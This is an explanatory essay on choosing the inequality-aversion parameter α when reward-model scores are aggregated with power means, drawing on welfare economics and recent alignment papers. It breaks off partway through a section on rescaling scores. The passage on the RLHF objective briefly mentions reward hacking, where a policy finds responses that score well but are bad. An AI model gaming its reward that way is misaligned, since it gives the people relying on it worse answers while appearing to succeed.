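# Choosing an inequality-aversion parameter when combining reward models

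## Reward models and the inequality-aversion parameter

A reward model is an AI model, trained on human judgements, that scores another AI system's responses numerically. Developers train chatbots and other assistants to produce responses that score well. They often have several reward models, perhaps one for each group of users or one for each quality they want in an answer, so they need an aggregation rule, a function that combines the scores into the one number that training is meant to increase. The arithmetic mean is the common choice, though some developers use the geometric mean or the minimum. All three belong to a family of averages with one adjustable parameter, called inequality aversion in welfare economics and often written α. This parameter sets how much more a gain to a low score counts than the same gain to a high score. Economists developed these averages to compare income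 distributions, and the same mathematics applies to reward scores.

### Turning comparisons into scores

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that made ChatGPT possible. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. First, developers fine-tune a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Third, they have the language model write responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In this third step, the language model is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each response to a prompt. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training procedure later models followed, used 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for the third step.

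The human data are mostly comparisons. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Getting from such choices to a score takes an assumption about how people choose, and the most common one, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), dates from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. Each response $i$ has a hidden score $r_i$, and the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ is

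$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to win a comparison. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it an 88% chance.

To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and attach a small extra layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust the whole thing to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

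$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

on average over the comparisons. The loss is small when the chosen response already has a clear lead and grows steadily when the rejected one is ahead.

These formulas depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves each predicted probability unchanged, so the comparisons don't determine the zero of the scale. This is harmless with a single reward model, but not when someone averages several of them with any α above 0.

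In the last step the policy $\pi$ faces the objective

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model as it was before this step. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty exists because the reward model is only a proxy. A policy that chases the score without restraint tends to find responses that score well and are bad, a failure that researchers call reward hacking.

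RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Many recipes add rewards based on checks a program can run, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right. DeepSeek's R1 recipe, as Lambert describes it, ends with a round of reinforcement learning that combines these rewards with scores from preference reward models.

### Why there is more than one score

One reason to use several reward models is that people disagree. A developer can ignore the disagreement and train a single reward model on everyone's pooled comparisons, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pooling implicitly aggregates preferences. If four in five labellers prefer one response to another, the fitted Bradley–Terry reward gap is log 4, about 1.4, whether the fifth labeller slightly prefers the other response or finds the winning one intolerable. Scoring responses separately for each person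 at least makes it possible to represent that difference.

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, took that route at DeepMind. They put British participants into small groups and had each person write a short opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model then drafted 16 candidate statements that the group might agree on. The reward model read the question, one person's opinion and one candidate, and predicted how far that person would agree. Running it once per person gave a list of scores for each candidate. The researchers combined each list with a welfare function from the α family and kept the candidate with the highest result. (Strictly this is one network, with the person's opinion as an input. For the purposes of aggregation it amounts to one reward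 model per person.)

The other main reason is that a good answer has several qualities, and an answer can have some but lack others. In *RVPO*, Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) trained models at Apple on medical and scientific questions, each with its own checklist of 5 to 17 criteria, and treated every criterion as a separate reward. They object to the arithmetic mean because a strong score on one criterion can cancel a serious failure on another, which they call constraint neglect. Their work builds on the training method in *GDPO* (Liu and colleagues, 2026), which puts each reward on a standard scale before adding them up.

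*GTAlign* (2025) combines a more unusual pair of scores, the user's welfare and the language model's own welfare, by taking their geometric mean. Some developers train several reward models to estimate the same quantity, which is called a reward-model ensemble, hoping to detect errors in one by comparing it with the others. The arithmetic for combining the scores is the same in all these cases, but a low score can mean either that a person is unhappy or that an estimate is wrong.

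### The power mean

Take $n$ scores $u_1,\dots,u_n$, all positive. The power mean with inequality aversion α is

$$W_\alpha=\left(\frac{u_1^{\,1-\alpha}+u_2^{\,1-\alpha}+\dots+u_n^{\,1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}, \qquad \alpha\ge 0,\ \alpha\neq 1.$$

At α = 0, both exponents are 1 and the formula is the arithmetic mean. Economists call this case utilitarian because it ranks options by the sum of the scores.

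At α = 1 the outer exponent would be 1/0, so we take the limit as α approaches 1. When $t = 1-\alpha$ is close to 0, $u^t$ is close to $1 + t\log u$, so the logarithm of the whole expression is close to the average of the $\log u_i$. Undoing the logarithm gives the geometric mean, $(u_1u_2\cdots u_n)^{1/n}$, which ranks options exactly as the product of the scores does. That product is called Nash welfare, after John Nash, whose solution to the bargaining problem maximises a product of gains.

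As α grows without limit, the power mean approaches the smallest score. For α above 1, it lies between the minimum and the minimum multiplied by $n^{1/(\alpha-1)}$, a factor that shrinks towards 1 as α grows. With five scores and α = 10, the factor is 1.2, so the mean can exceed the lowest score by at most 20%. This limit is often named after John Rawls. The label is loose, because Rawls's principle concerned the prospects of the worst-off group in a society's basic institutions, not individual utility scores.

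Raw Bradley–Terry scores are often negative, and the formula has no sensible meaning for negative scores. When α ≥ 1, a single score of 0 also makes the whole average 0, however high the others are. *GTAlign* treats this as an advantage of the geometric mean, because no amount of benefit to one side can make up for zero benefit to the other.

Negative values of α are mathematically possible, but they would reward taking from low scores to raise high ones. Economists usually require instead that moving a fixed amount from a better-off person to a worse-off one count as an improvement, as long as the two do not change places. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) notes that this requirement, the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle, keeps the exponent $1-\alpha$ from exceeding 1.

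### Atkinson's equivalent income and the weight on each score

The British economist Tony Atkinson introduced this form for incomes in *On the measurement of inequality* (1970). He objected that the usual statistics of inequality, such as the Gini coefficient, contain hidden judgements about who matters more, and he wanted to make those judgements explicit. A 1969 paper by Serge-Christophe Kolm had presented similar ideas, but Atkinson learned of it only after a journal had accepted his own.

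His main device was the equally distributed equivalent, which is the income that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone received it. He took the idea from the theory of risk, in which a cautious person values a gamble the same as some guaranteed sum, usually less than the gamble pays on average. The power mean is this equivalent, so if five scores have a power mean of 0.58, a judge with that α is indifferent between those scores and 0.58 for everyone. Atkinson's index of inequality is one minus the ratio of the equivalent to the arithmetic mean. It measures the share of the total that the judge would give up in return for perfect equality.

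The power function follows from a condition Atkinson placed on measured inequality. Suppose the judge values an income $y$ at $v(y)$ and adds up these values. *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy* (Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues, 2017) explains that Atkinson wanted measured inequality to stay the same when all incomes rise or fall in the same proportion, as when converting pounds into dollars. That holds only if each 1% rise in $y$ lowers the marginal value $v'(y)$ by a constant percentage, α. So $v'(y)$ is proportional to $y^{-\alpha}$, and integrating gives $y^{1-\alpha}/(1-\alpha)$, or $\log y$ when α = 1. Multiplying only one person's scores, rather than everyone's by the same constant, can still change measured inequality.

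The same expression gives the weight on each score. Differentiating the power mean,

$$\frac{\partial W_\alpha}{\partial u_i}=\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{W_\alpha}{u_i}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Within one set of scores, $W_\alpha$ and $n$ are the same for everybody, so the weight on person $i$ is proportional to $u_i^{-\alpha}$. A person gets more than the equal share $1/n$ of weight if their score is below the equally distributed equivalent, and less if it is above. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, use the additive version, $\sum u_i^{1-\alpha}/(1-\alpha)$, for life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. This version gives people the same relative weights and ranks any two sets of scores in the same order, though its values differ.

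Atkinson suggested thinking of the weights in terms of a leaky bucket that carries money from a richer person to a poorer one and spills some on the way. The weights determine how much can spill before the transfer is no longer worth making. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, works out the case where one person has twice the income of the other. A judge with α = 1 accepts a loss of up to 50 cents from each dollar, while one with α = 0.2 accepts up to 13 cents.

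### Five people and three responses

Suppose five people score three possible responses from 0 to 1. Four of them have identical tastes, and the fifth has different ones.

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each majority member | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Minority member | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Arithmetic mean (α = 0) | **0.74** | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean (α = 1) | 0.58 | **0.66** | 0.50 |
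| Power mean at α = 2 | 0.35 | **0.64** | 0.50 |
| Minimum (α → ∞) | 0.10 | 0.40 | **0.50** |

A wins under the arithmetic mean, B under the geometric mean and C under the minimum, although the individual scores are the same in all three cases. A's combined score falls steeply as α rises, and by α = 2 it is below C's, even though four people out of five like C much less than A. B's combined score falls much less because its one low score is not very low. Atkinson's index at α = 1, which is the proportion by which the geometric mean falls below the arithmetic mean, is 22% for A and less than 3% for B.

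The marginal weights explain the pattern. At A each majority member's score is nine times the minority member's, so a small gain to the minority member counts $9^\alpha$ times as much as the same gain to one majority member. That factor is 1 at α = 0, 3 at α = 0.5, 9 at α = 1 and 81 at α = 2. Since the majority has four people, a small gain to the minority member outweighs an equal loss to each of them only when the factor exceeds 4, which happens at α above about 0.63. At B the ratio of scores is only 1.9, so the factor at α = 1 is also 1.9. At C everyone has the same score, so everyone has the same weight whatever α is.

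A single reward model trained on the five people's pooled comparisons would put A first, since four of the five prefer it to either alternative. The arithmetic mean also puts A first here, but this is a coincidence. If the majority's score for A were 0.76 instead of 0.90, they would still barely prefer it to B, but A's arithmetic mean would fall to 0.63, behind B. The pooled comparisons would not change, so the reward model would still put A first.

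The winner under the geometric mean also depends on where zero is set, since adding 1 to every score in the table would make A the winner again.

### The same parameter under other letters

The symbol for this parameter varies by field. Researchers who follow Atkinson in measuring inequality write ε. Philosophers who defend prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms, often write γ, as does *When to Ask a Question* (2026), a paper on when AI tools should ask their users for clarification. Computer scientists tend to give the exponent, $1-\alpha$, its own symbol instead. This reverses the direction, so a lower exponent means more aversion to inequality. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) calls this exponent $r$ and describes it as a measure of optimism, because raising it moves the average towards the highest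 value.

The letter ρ needs particular care because its meaning differs between papers. *GTAlign* uses ρ for the exponent and α for the weight on the user, whereas *Heterogeneous Elasticities, Aggregation, and Retransformation Bias* (2026), an economics paper, uses ρ for inequality aversion itself.

| Literature | Symbol | Relation to α |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality measurement | ε | ε = α |
| Prioritarian philosophy; *When to Ask a Question* | γ | γ = α |
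| Cost–benefit analysis | η | η = α, applied to money |
| *Heterogeneous Elasticities* | ρ | ρ = α |
| *GTAlign* | ρ | ρ = 1 − α |
| Fair division | p | p = 1 − α |
| *Beyond Mixtures and Products* | r | r = 1 − α |
| Montero and colleagues | k | k = α − 1, applied to exponentiated scores |

Two of these rows differ in meaning as well as notation. When economists apply the formula to money, the curvature can reflect only that an extra pound benefits a rich person less than a poor one, without any aversion to inequality in wellbeing. *Heterogeneous Elasticities* treats this interpretation of the exponent as incompatible with Atkinson's. An η estimated from incomes therefore can't be used directly as α for scores that already measure how satisfied people are.

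The last row arises because scores can be negative. Montero and colleagues standardise each reward, which leaves roughly half the values below zero, and then take a soft minimum, a smooth formula that moves from the mean to the minimum as $k$ rises. If $Z_j$ is a standardised reward, their formula equals the logarithm of a power mean of the positive numbers $e^{Z_j}$ with exponent $-k$, so α = 1 + $k$. At $k$ = 0 it reduces to the arithmetic mean of the $Z_j$, which is α = 0 in terms of the standardised rewards and α = 1 in terms of their exponentials.

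## What the scores stand for and why low ones might count more

In the five-person example, Response A had four scores of 0.90 and one of 0.10. If each score belongs to a different person, one of them gets a bad result, and fairness might require giving that person's score extra weight. The scores could instead be ratings of a single answer for accuracy, clarity, tone, length and safety. Then no particular person loses out, but a 0.10 for safety may spoil the answer however good the rest is. Or the scores could be five reward models' estimates of the same thing. In that case at least one model is wrong, and the 0.10 may mean that the other four missed something.

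All three situations can justify an α above 0. When the scores represent different people, the reason is fairness. When they are repeated estimates, it is caution about error. When they measure different qualities, it is complementarity, meaning that one quality is worth less when another is missing. If every score were exactly right, a response would still serve some people better than others, and it would still be better in some ways than in others. The five estimates, however, would be identical, so every α would give the same result for them.

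Developers can't always tell from the data which situation they are in, because an annotator who misread the prompt and one with unusual values can produce the same labels. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) draws the line at inherent disagreement, where annotators want different things and fitting a reward model means aggregating their preferences as well as estimating them.

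### Harsanyi's case for adding up

The main argument for α = 0 between people is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It concerns prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state its premises roughly as follows:

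1. How good prospects are for each person follows the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty.
2. How good prospects are morally follows the same axioms.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally. If it is also better for someone, it is morally better. (Economists call this ex-ante Pareto, "ex ante" because it applies before anyone knows the outcome.)

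The conclusion is that one prospect is morally better than another exactly when its sum of individual utilities, measured on suitably chosen scales, is higher.

A person's best outcome has utility 1 and their worst has utility 0. An outcome in between has utility $p$ if it is exactly as good for that person as a gamble with probability $p$ of the best outcome and probability $1-p$ of the worst.

The proof for two people, Ann and Bob, is short. Write $V(a,b)$ for the moral value of an outcome with utility $a$ for Ann and $b$ for Bob, and set $V(0,0)=0$. Now compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads brings Ann $a$ and Bob $b$, while tails leaves both with 0. In the second, heads brings Ann $a$ and leaves Bob with 0, while tails brings Bob $b$ and leaves Ann with 0. Ann has a half chance of $a$ either way, and Bob has a half chance of $b$. The tosses are equally good for each of them, so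 by the third premise they are equally good morally:

$$\tfrac12 V(a,b)+\tfrac12 V(0,0)=\tfrac12 V(a,0)+\tfrac12 V(0,b).$$

Hence $V(a,b)=V(a,0)+V(0,b)$. While Bob stays at 0, the moral ranking has to agree with Ann's. For her, $a$ for certain is as good as a probability $a$ of getting 1, so $V(a,0)=a\,V(1,0)$. The same goes for Bob, and so

$$V(a,b)=w_A\,a+w_B\,b,$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are constants. An extra unit of utility for Ann counts the same whether she has a lot already or almost none.

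The proof does not require the two weights to be equal. Mongin (1994) gives the general conclusion as $u=\sum a_iu_i+b$, with a separate weight for each person. Harsanyi's original third premise required only that prospects equally good for everyone be equally good morally, which by itself allows zero or even negative weights. Equal weights need a further assumption about how Ann's scale compares with Bob's.

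Anyone who wants α above 0 has to reject one of Harsanyi's premises or deny that these utilities measure well-being. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark made the second objection, arguing that Harsanyi's utilities describe how people rank gambles and that well-being might be a different quantity. If utility were the square root of well-being, for instance, adding up utilities would be the same as applying α = 0.5 to well-being. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that the word "well-being" did not refer to any one precise scale before decision theory, so the dispute is mostly about words.

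*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites Harsanyi to justify training a model on the average utility of its users. But those utilities come from noisy choices between pairs of responses, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Reward scores of this kind measure how consistently someone chooses, not which gambles they would accept, so Harsanyi's theorem gives no reason to think they are the right numbers to add.

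Others reject the second premise. Suppose only one of Ann and Bob can receive a benefit, and it would be equally good whichever of them got it. Expected utility theory then implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to Ann. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer.

### Five axioms

The prioritarian case starts from distributions of well-being and leaves risk aside. Matthew Adler, a legal scholar at Duke University, makes it in *Measuring Social Welfare* with five axioms, which Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, sets out in a review of the book:

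- Strong Pareto: if someone is better off and nobody is worse off, the outcome is better.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person has which level of well-being.
- Pigou–Dalton: a transfer of well-being that narrows the gap between two people, with nothing lost on the way, is an improvement.
- Separability: people who are equally well off under both options have no influence on which option is better.
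- Continuity: if one outcome is better than another, it is still better after a small enough change.

| Rule | How it ranks outcomes | Axioms it violates |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | By the sum of well-being | Pigou–Dalton |
| Rank-weighted, such as the Gini rule | By a weighted sum, with the largest weight on whoever is lowest | Separability |
| Leximin | By the lowest level, then the second lowest if those are equal, and so on | Continuity |
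| Sufficientarian | With absolute priority for people below a threshold, and no special priority above it | Pigou–Dalton, continuity |
| Prioritarian | By the sum of a concave function of well-being | None |

Pigou–Dalton is the only one of the five axioms on which prioritarians and utilitarians disagree. Utilitarians accept the same principle for money, since a pound usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, but the axiom applies it to well-being itself. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, defend it by comparing claims. The worse-off person has a claim to the transfer and the better-off person has a claim against it. They argue that because both have the same amount at stake, the worse-off person's claim is stronger. A utilitarian can reply that this assumes the point at issue, since two claims to the same amount of well-being are equally strong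 unless being badly off already counts for something. The economist Partha Dasgupta, whom Adler and Treich quote, thought prioritarianism too ad hoc to deserve a name.

The Gini rule isn't separable, so a person who is indifferent between two responses can still affect which one wins. Suppose three people score two responses, and the rule gives weights of 5, 3 and 1 to the lowest, middle and highest scores. Ann and Bob score the first response 0.4 and 0.6, and the second 0.3 and 0.8. Cat gives both the same score. If that score is 0.9, the second response wins by 4.8 to 4.7. If it is 0.1, the first wins by 2.3 to 2.2. This can't happen under a power mean with a finite α, so a developer using one can add a stakeholder who is indifferent between all the candidates without changing which of them comes first.

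Leximin also differs from taking the minimum. If two responses score (0.1, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.5), leximin ranks the first higher, while the minimum ranks them equally, which violates strong Pareto. As α rises, the ranking approaches leximin, although the value of the power mean approaches the minimum. A developer who trains on the minimum gives the policy no reward for improving any score except the lowest.

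Many concave functions satisfy the five axioms. Adler needs a sixth, about rescaling well-being, to narrow them down to the α family.

The five axioms can coexist with Harsanyi's theorem because none of them involves risk. The conflict appears once the options are gambles. Suppose Ann and Bob can each have 0.45 for certain, or a single coin toss can decide whether both get 0.9 or both get 0.1. The toss gives each an expected utility of 0.5, so both are better off with it. A prioritarian with α = 1 who maximises the expected sum of logarithms chooses the certain 0.45, since log 0.45 is −0.80 and the average of log 0.9 and log 0.1 is −1.20. Many prioritarians accept this result and apply the Pareto principle only when outcomes are certain. The example is still awkward for them because Ann and Bob end up equally well off whichever way the coin lands, so neither gains at the other's expense.

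### The worst off, and inequality as such

Harsanyi also argued for adding up by imagining an observer who must choose between societies, with an equal chance of turning out to be any member of each. He thought a rational observer would choose the society with the highest average utility. John Rawls used a similar device in *A Theory of Justice*, but his choosers know nothing about who they will be and pick the principles that make the worst position as good as possible. Greaves points out that this departs from standard decision theory, and Rawls defended it only for cases where the choosers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and face alternatives with outcomes they could not accept. Those conditions might hold when people are choosing a constitution, but they seldom hold for two drafts of an email, where the developer can assume an equal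 chance of being any user and the worse draft is merely annoying.

The standard objection to leximin is that a tiny loss to one person can outweigh large gains to everyone else. Suppose a change raises 999 people from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers one person from 0.5 to 0.499. Leximin ranks the change as a worsening, and would do so even if a billion people gained. In Nebel's two-person version, levels of (1, 3) are better than (1, 2), but if the first person's level in (1, 3) falls below 1 by any amount, (1, 2) ranks higher.

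Under any finite α, enough small gains can outweigh a loss. Suppose one person falls from 0.5 to 0.1 while others rise from 0.50 to 0.51. At α = 0 the change is an improvement if more than 40 people gain. At α = 1 it takes more than 81, and at α = 2 more than 204. Whether 205 people's barely noticeable gains should justify one person's large loss is a fair question too, and some people will find every finite α too permissive. (Very high values have problems of their own, which philosophers call calibration dilemmas.)

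Concern for the worse off is different from concern about inequality, though the two are easy to confuse. Adler and Norheim (2022), in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, trace the distinction to a 1991 lecture by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who built on an example from Thomas Nagel. A parent has a healthy child and a child with a serious health condition, and must choose whether the family will live in the city, where treatment is available, or in the suburb. In the city, the healthy child's well-being would be 20 and the other's 10. In the suburb, they would be 25 and 9. A utilitarian chooses the suburb because the total there is 34 rather than 30. An egalitarian may choose the city because the gap between the children is smaller there. A prioritarian may choose it because a gain from 9 to 10 matters more than a gain from 20 to 25, however the two children compare with each other. Parfit compared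 this to altitude, since people high up find it harder to breathe whether or not anyone else is lower down.

If we take Parfit's numbers at face value, Nash welfare is still higher for the suburb (25 × 9 = 225) than for the city (20 × 10 = 200). The city scores higher only if α is above about 1.9. Developers sometimes choose the geometric mean because it sounds strongly protective of the worse off, but in this case maximizing it would leave the sick child untreated.

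In Adler and Norheim's terms, the two views differ over separability, which prioritarians accept and egalitarians reject. In *The Equivalence of Egalitarianism and Prioritarianism*, Enflo (2022) agrees that the theories explain things differently but argues that they can use the same measures. The power mean, for example, gives the same ranking as a sum of concave functions, the standard prioritarian measure. It also equals the arithmetic mean multiplied by one minus Atkinson's index, so it has the form of what Enflo calls the standard egalitarian measure, total welfare multiplied by a measure of equality.

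The person choosing α therefore doesn't need to settle the question for one group of people and one set of options, but it matters once a developer adds up results across groups. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.2 and everyone in another scores 0.8. Neither group has any internal inequality, so taking a power mean within each group values a small gain to everyone in the first the same as an equal gain to everyone in the second. The sum of logarithms values the first gain four times as much.

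### Whether approval is welfare

All of these arguments are about well-being, and Adler means well-being over a whole lifetime. A reward model predicts something much narrower, such as which response a person will choose or how strongly they will agree with a statement. Adler and Treich assume, as economists commonly do, that people are better off when they get what they prefer, but they note rival views on which well-being is happiness or objective goods. Even on the preference view, the relevant preferences are about a person's own circumstances. A participant in Bakker and colleagues' experiment could agree strongly with a statement about speed limits and be no better off for it.

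*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) moves directly from preference to welfare. Its method finds how much weight each stakeholder puts on the features of an outcome, scales each stakeholder's list of weights to the same length, and averages the lists. It calls the result average stakeholder welfare. But people can have views about who should receive a heart without ever needing one. The scaling also gives someone who barely cares the same influence as someone who cares intensely, which is reasonable in a vote but odd when measuring well-being.

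Scores from a reward model trained on pooled comparisons are an even poorer measure of welfare, because pooling hides how strongly a minority feels. Aouad and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, the fitted model gives more weight to users whose choices are less predictable and less weight to those with the strongest preferences.

If scores measure only preference, the prioritarian argument for setting α above 0 no longer applies directly. A comfortable person with fussy tastes may give a response 0.10 while someone in real need gives it 0.90, and raising α then helps the comfortable person instead of the one in need. Raising α also gives more weight to people whose scores are low because they wanted something objectionable.

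There can still be a case for α above 0, but it needs another basis, such as the value of compromise. Compromise is a good reason for Bakker and colleagues, whose system wrote one statement for a whole group to endorse, but a weaker one for an assistant that talks to users one at a time and could give each a different answer.

### Qualities of one answer

When the scores measure qualities, the relevant theory comes from the economics of production and consumption. Economists use a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function to describe how far one good can stand in for another. For two qualities $q_1$ and $q_2$ with weights $a$ and $1-a$, it is a weighted power mean:

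$$Q=\left(a\,q_1^{\,1-\alpha}+(1-a)\,q_2^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

To make up for a small loss of $q_2$, an answer needs a gain in $q_1$ that is

$$\frac{1-a}{a}\left(\frac{q_1}{q_2}\right)^{\alpha}$$

times as large. Suppose an answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for clarity, with equal weights. At α = 0, a small loss of clarity needs an equal gain in accuracy to offset it. At α = 1 it needs three times as much, and at α = 2 nine times. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage change in the ratio $q_1/q_2$ that goes with a 1% change in this exchange rate. It equals 1/α, so it is infinite for perfect substitutes and falls towards 0 for things that are useful only together, like left and right shoes.

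The same formula can describe one person's tastes, with no question of fairness. Adler and Treich mention work by Sterner and Persson, who put both consumption and environmental quality into the utility function of a well-known climate model. They found that the best path for emissions was highly sensitive to how easily one could substitute for the other. This ease of substitution is a separate parameter from inequality aversion, which governs how one person's well-being trades off against another's. A developer whose users each score several qualities may likewise need two values of α, one for combining the qualities into each user's overall score and one for combining those scores across users.

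The axioms used for comparing people's welfare mostly fail when the scores stand for qualities of an answer. Anonymity would mean that swapping an answer's safety and brevity scores makes no difference. Pigou–Dalton would mean that losing some accuracy to gain the same amount of politeness is an improvement whenever politeness is lower, but politeness, unlike a person, can't have a claim to a larger share. Separability is also doubtful, since good citations may be worth a lot when the answer is correct and nothing when it is wrong. With three or more qualities, the CES function also makes every pair equally easy to substitute.

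People and qualities also differ in how they are counted. The number of people is a fact, but a developer can double the influence of "accuracy" by splitting it into two criteria. When the scores stand for qualities, choosing α is therefore largely a matter of measuring how much a poor score on one quality lowers people's judgement of the whole answer.

*GTAlign* illustrates the trouble with using fairness arguments in a problem about qualities. It requires a formula that treats the user's welfare $U$ and the language model's welfare $L$ symmetrically, rises whenever either rises, and is zero whenever either is zero. It concludes that the geometric mean, $\sqrt{UL}$, is the right member of the CES family, but the requirements don't establish this. The zero condition rules out α below 1, yet α = 2 meets the requirements just as well as α = 1. The requirements also conflict at zero. If $U$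 is 0, an increase in $L$ must both raise the total and leave it at 0.

Neither $U$ nor $L$ measures welfare in Harsanyi's or Adler's sense. $U$ is 50% answer quality, 20% suitable length and 30% a score for keeping the reasoning short enough to read comfortably. $L$ is 40% answer quality, 20% suitable length, 20% correct format and 20% the quality of a payoff table that the model writes before answering. Because each is a weighted arithmetic mean, high scores on some components can make up for failure on another. A completely wrong answer with full marks for everything else would have $U$ = 0.5 and $L$ = 0.6, for a combined score of about 0.55. If the aim is to stop good formatting from compensating for a wrong answer, the geometric mean would need to combine the components within each score instead of $U$ and $L$.

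The experimental results appear to favour the geometric mean, but they are hard to interpret. On maths questions, training on $\sqrt{UL}$ gave average scores of 0.417 for $U$ and 0.611 for $L$, compared with 0.292 and 0.626 from training on the arithmetic mean. As expected, the lower score rose and the higher one fell slightly. The headline gain of 7.2% in "social welfare" is calculated with the same formula as the training reward, so it partly measures whether training worked. Surprisingly, the model trained on the geometric mean also had a higher *sum* of $U$ and $L$ on all four test sets. The model trained on the arithmetic mean therefore did worse on the objective it was trained for, which suggests that the two runs differed in how well training worked, not only in their objectives. Human raters preferred *GTAlign*'s answers, but the study compared them with answers from the model before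 reinforcement learning, not from the model trained on the arithmetic mean. The training prompt also included an instruction to choose the option with the highest sum of payoffs, not the highest product.

### Instructions as voters, and noisy scores

Some lists of scores don't fit any single interpretation. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) studies a problem from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends health messages to mothers and has a limited number of health workers to call them. A health worker might write "Prioritize low-income beneficiaries and older beneficiaries". A language model then writes 20 candidate reward functions, short programs that determine which women are more likely to get a call. The system scores each candidate on each clause of the instruction and combines the scores by taking their sum, product or minimum.

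The researchers describe the clauses as voters, but a woman who is both older and poor benefits from both clauses, while a woman who is neither benefits from none. Taking the minimum protects the clause with the lower score, and the worst-off woman may not fall under either clause. The user can also add clauses that don't refer to a group, such as one for maximizing total benefit or one against shifting benefits between women with different levels of education. These clauses describe qualities of an allocation, so anonymity between them and the group clauses makes little sense.

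In simulations with 2,100 women and 210 calls per round, all three aggregation rules did better than leaving the choice to the language model, both on the sum of the two groups' gains and on the smaller gain. Nash welfare did slightly worse than the sum on every measure. Adding clauses against side effects cut the measure of unintended shifts from 0.316 to 0.099, with no loss to the groups that the health worker had asked to prioritise. Here, the choice of what to score seems to have mattered at least as much as the choice of how to combine the scores.

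Verma and colleagues also treat their scores as noisy estimates. Suppose every estimated score is between $c$ and $1/c$ times the true score. Multiplying all the scores by $c$ multiplies their power mean by $c$, and raising any score never lowers it. The candidate with the highest estimated power mean therefore has a true power mean at least $c^2$ times the best candidate's. With $c$ = 0.9, the loss is at most 19%. This bound is the same for every α, so noise of this kind gives no reason to prefer the minimum to the mean.

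If five equally reliable reward models estimate the same quantity, with errors that are as likely to be too high as too low, the arithmetic mean is a sensible estimate. Giving low scores more weight requires a further reason. A developer might do so because a bad answer does more harm than a good answer does good. Training can also make the errors lopsided, since a policy that searches for high scores will tend to find responses that some reward models overrate. Developers who use reward-model ensembles worry mostly about this overrating. They can reduce it with better reward models. The reason for a high α weakens as the estimates improve, whereas better estimates of what five people want would not weaken the case for fairness between them.

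## Putting the scores on a common scale and fixing zero

Before choosing α, a developer has to decide what a score of 0 means for each person and whether one point on Ann's scale is worth as much as one point on Bob's. Moulin (2002) identifies the sum, the product and the egalitarian rule as the three leading ways to rank lists of utilities. Each of these rules works without a different part of this information, while the other values of α require nearly all of it.

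### Shifts and stretches

A shift adds a constant to the scores, and a stretch multiplies them by a positive constant. Either can apply to everyone's scores, using the same constant, or to one person's scores alone. The table shows which response wins in the five-person example after each change.

| Change to the scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | C |
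| Minority member's scores × 5 | B | B | B |
| Minority member's scores + 1 | A | A | A |
| Everyone's scores × 5 | A | B | C |
| Everyone's scores + 1 | A | A | C |

Multiplying the minority member's scores by 5 gives A, B and C arithmetic means of 0.82, 1.00 and 0.90, so B overtakes A. The response with the highest minimum also changes from C to B, since the lowest scores are now 0.50, 0.75 and 0.50. Every response's geometric mean rises by the same factor, the fifth root of 5, so the ranking by geometric mean can't change.

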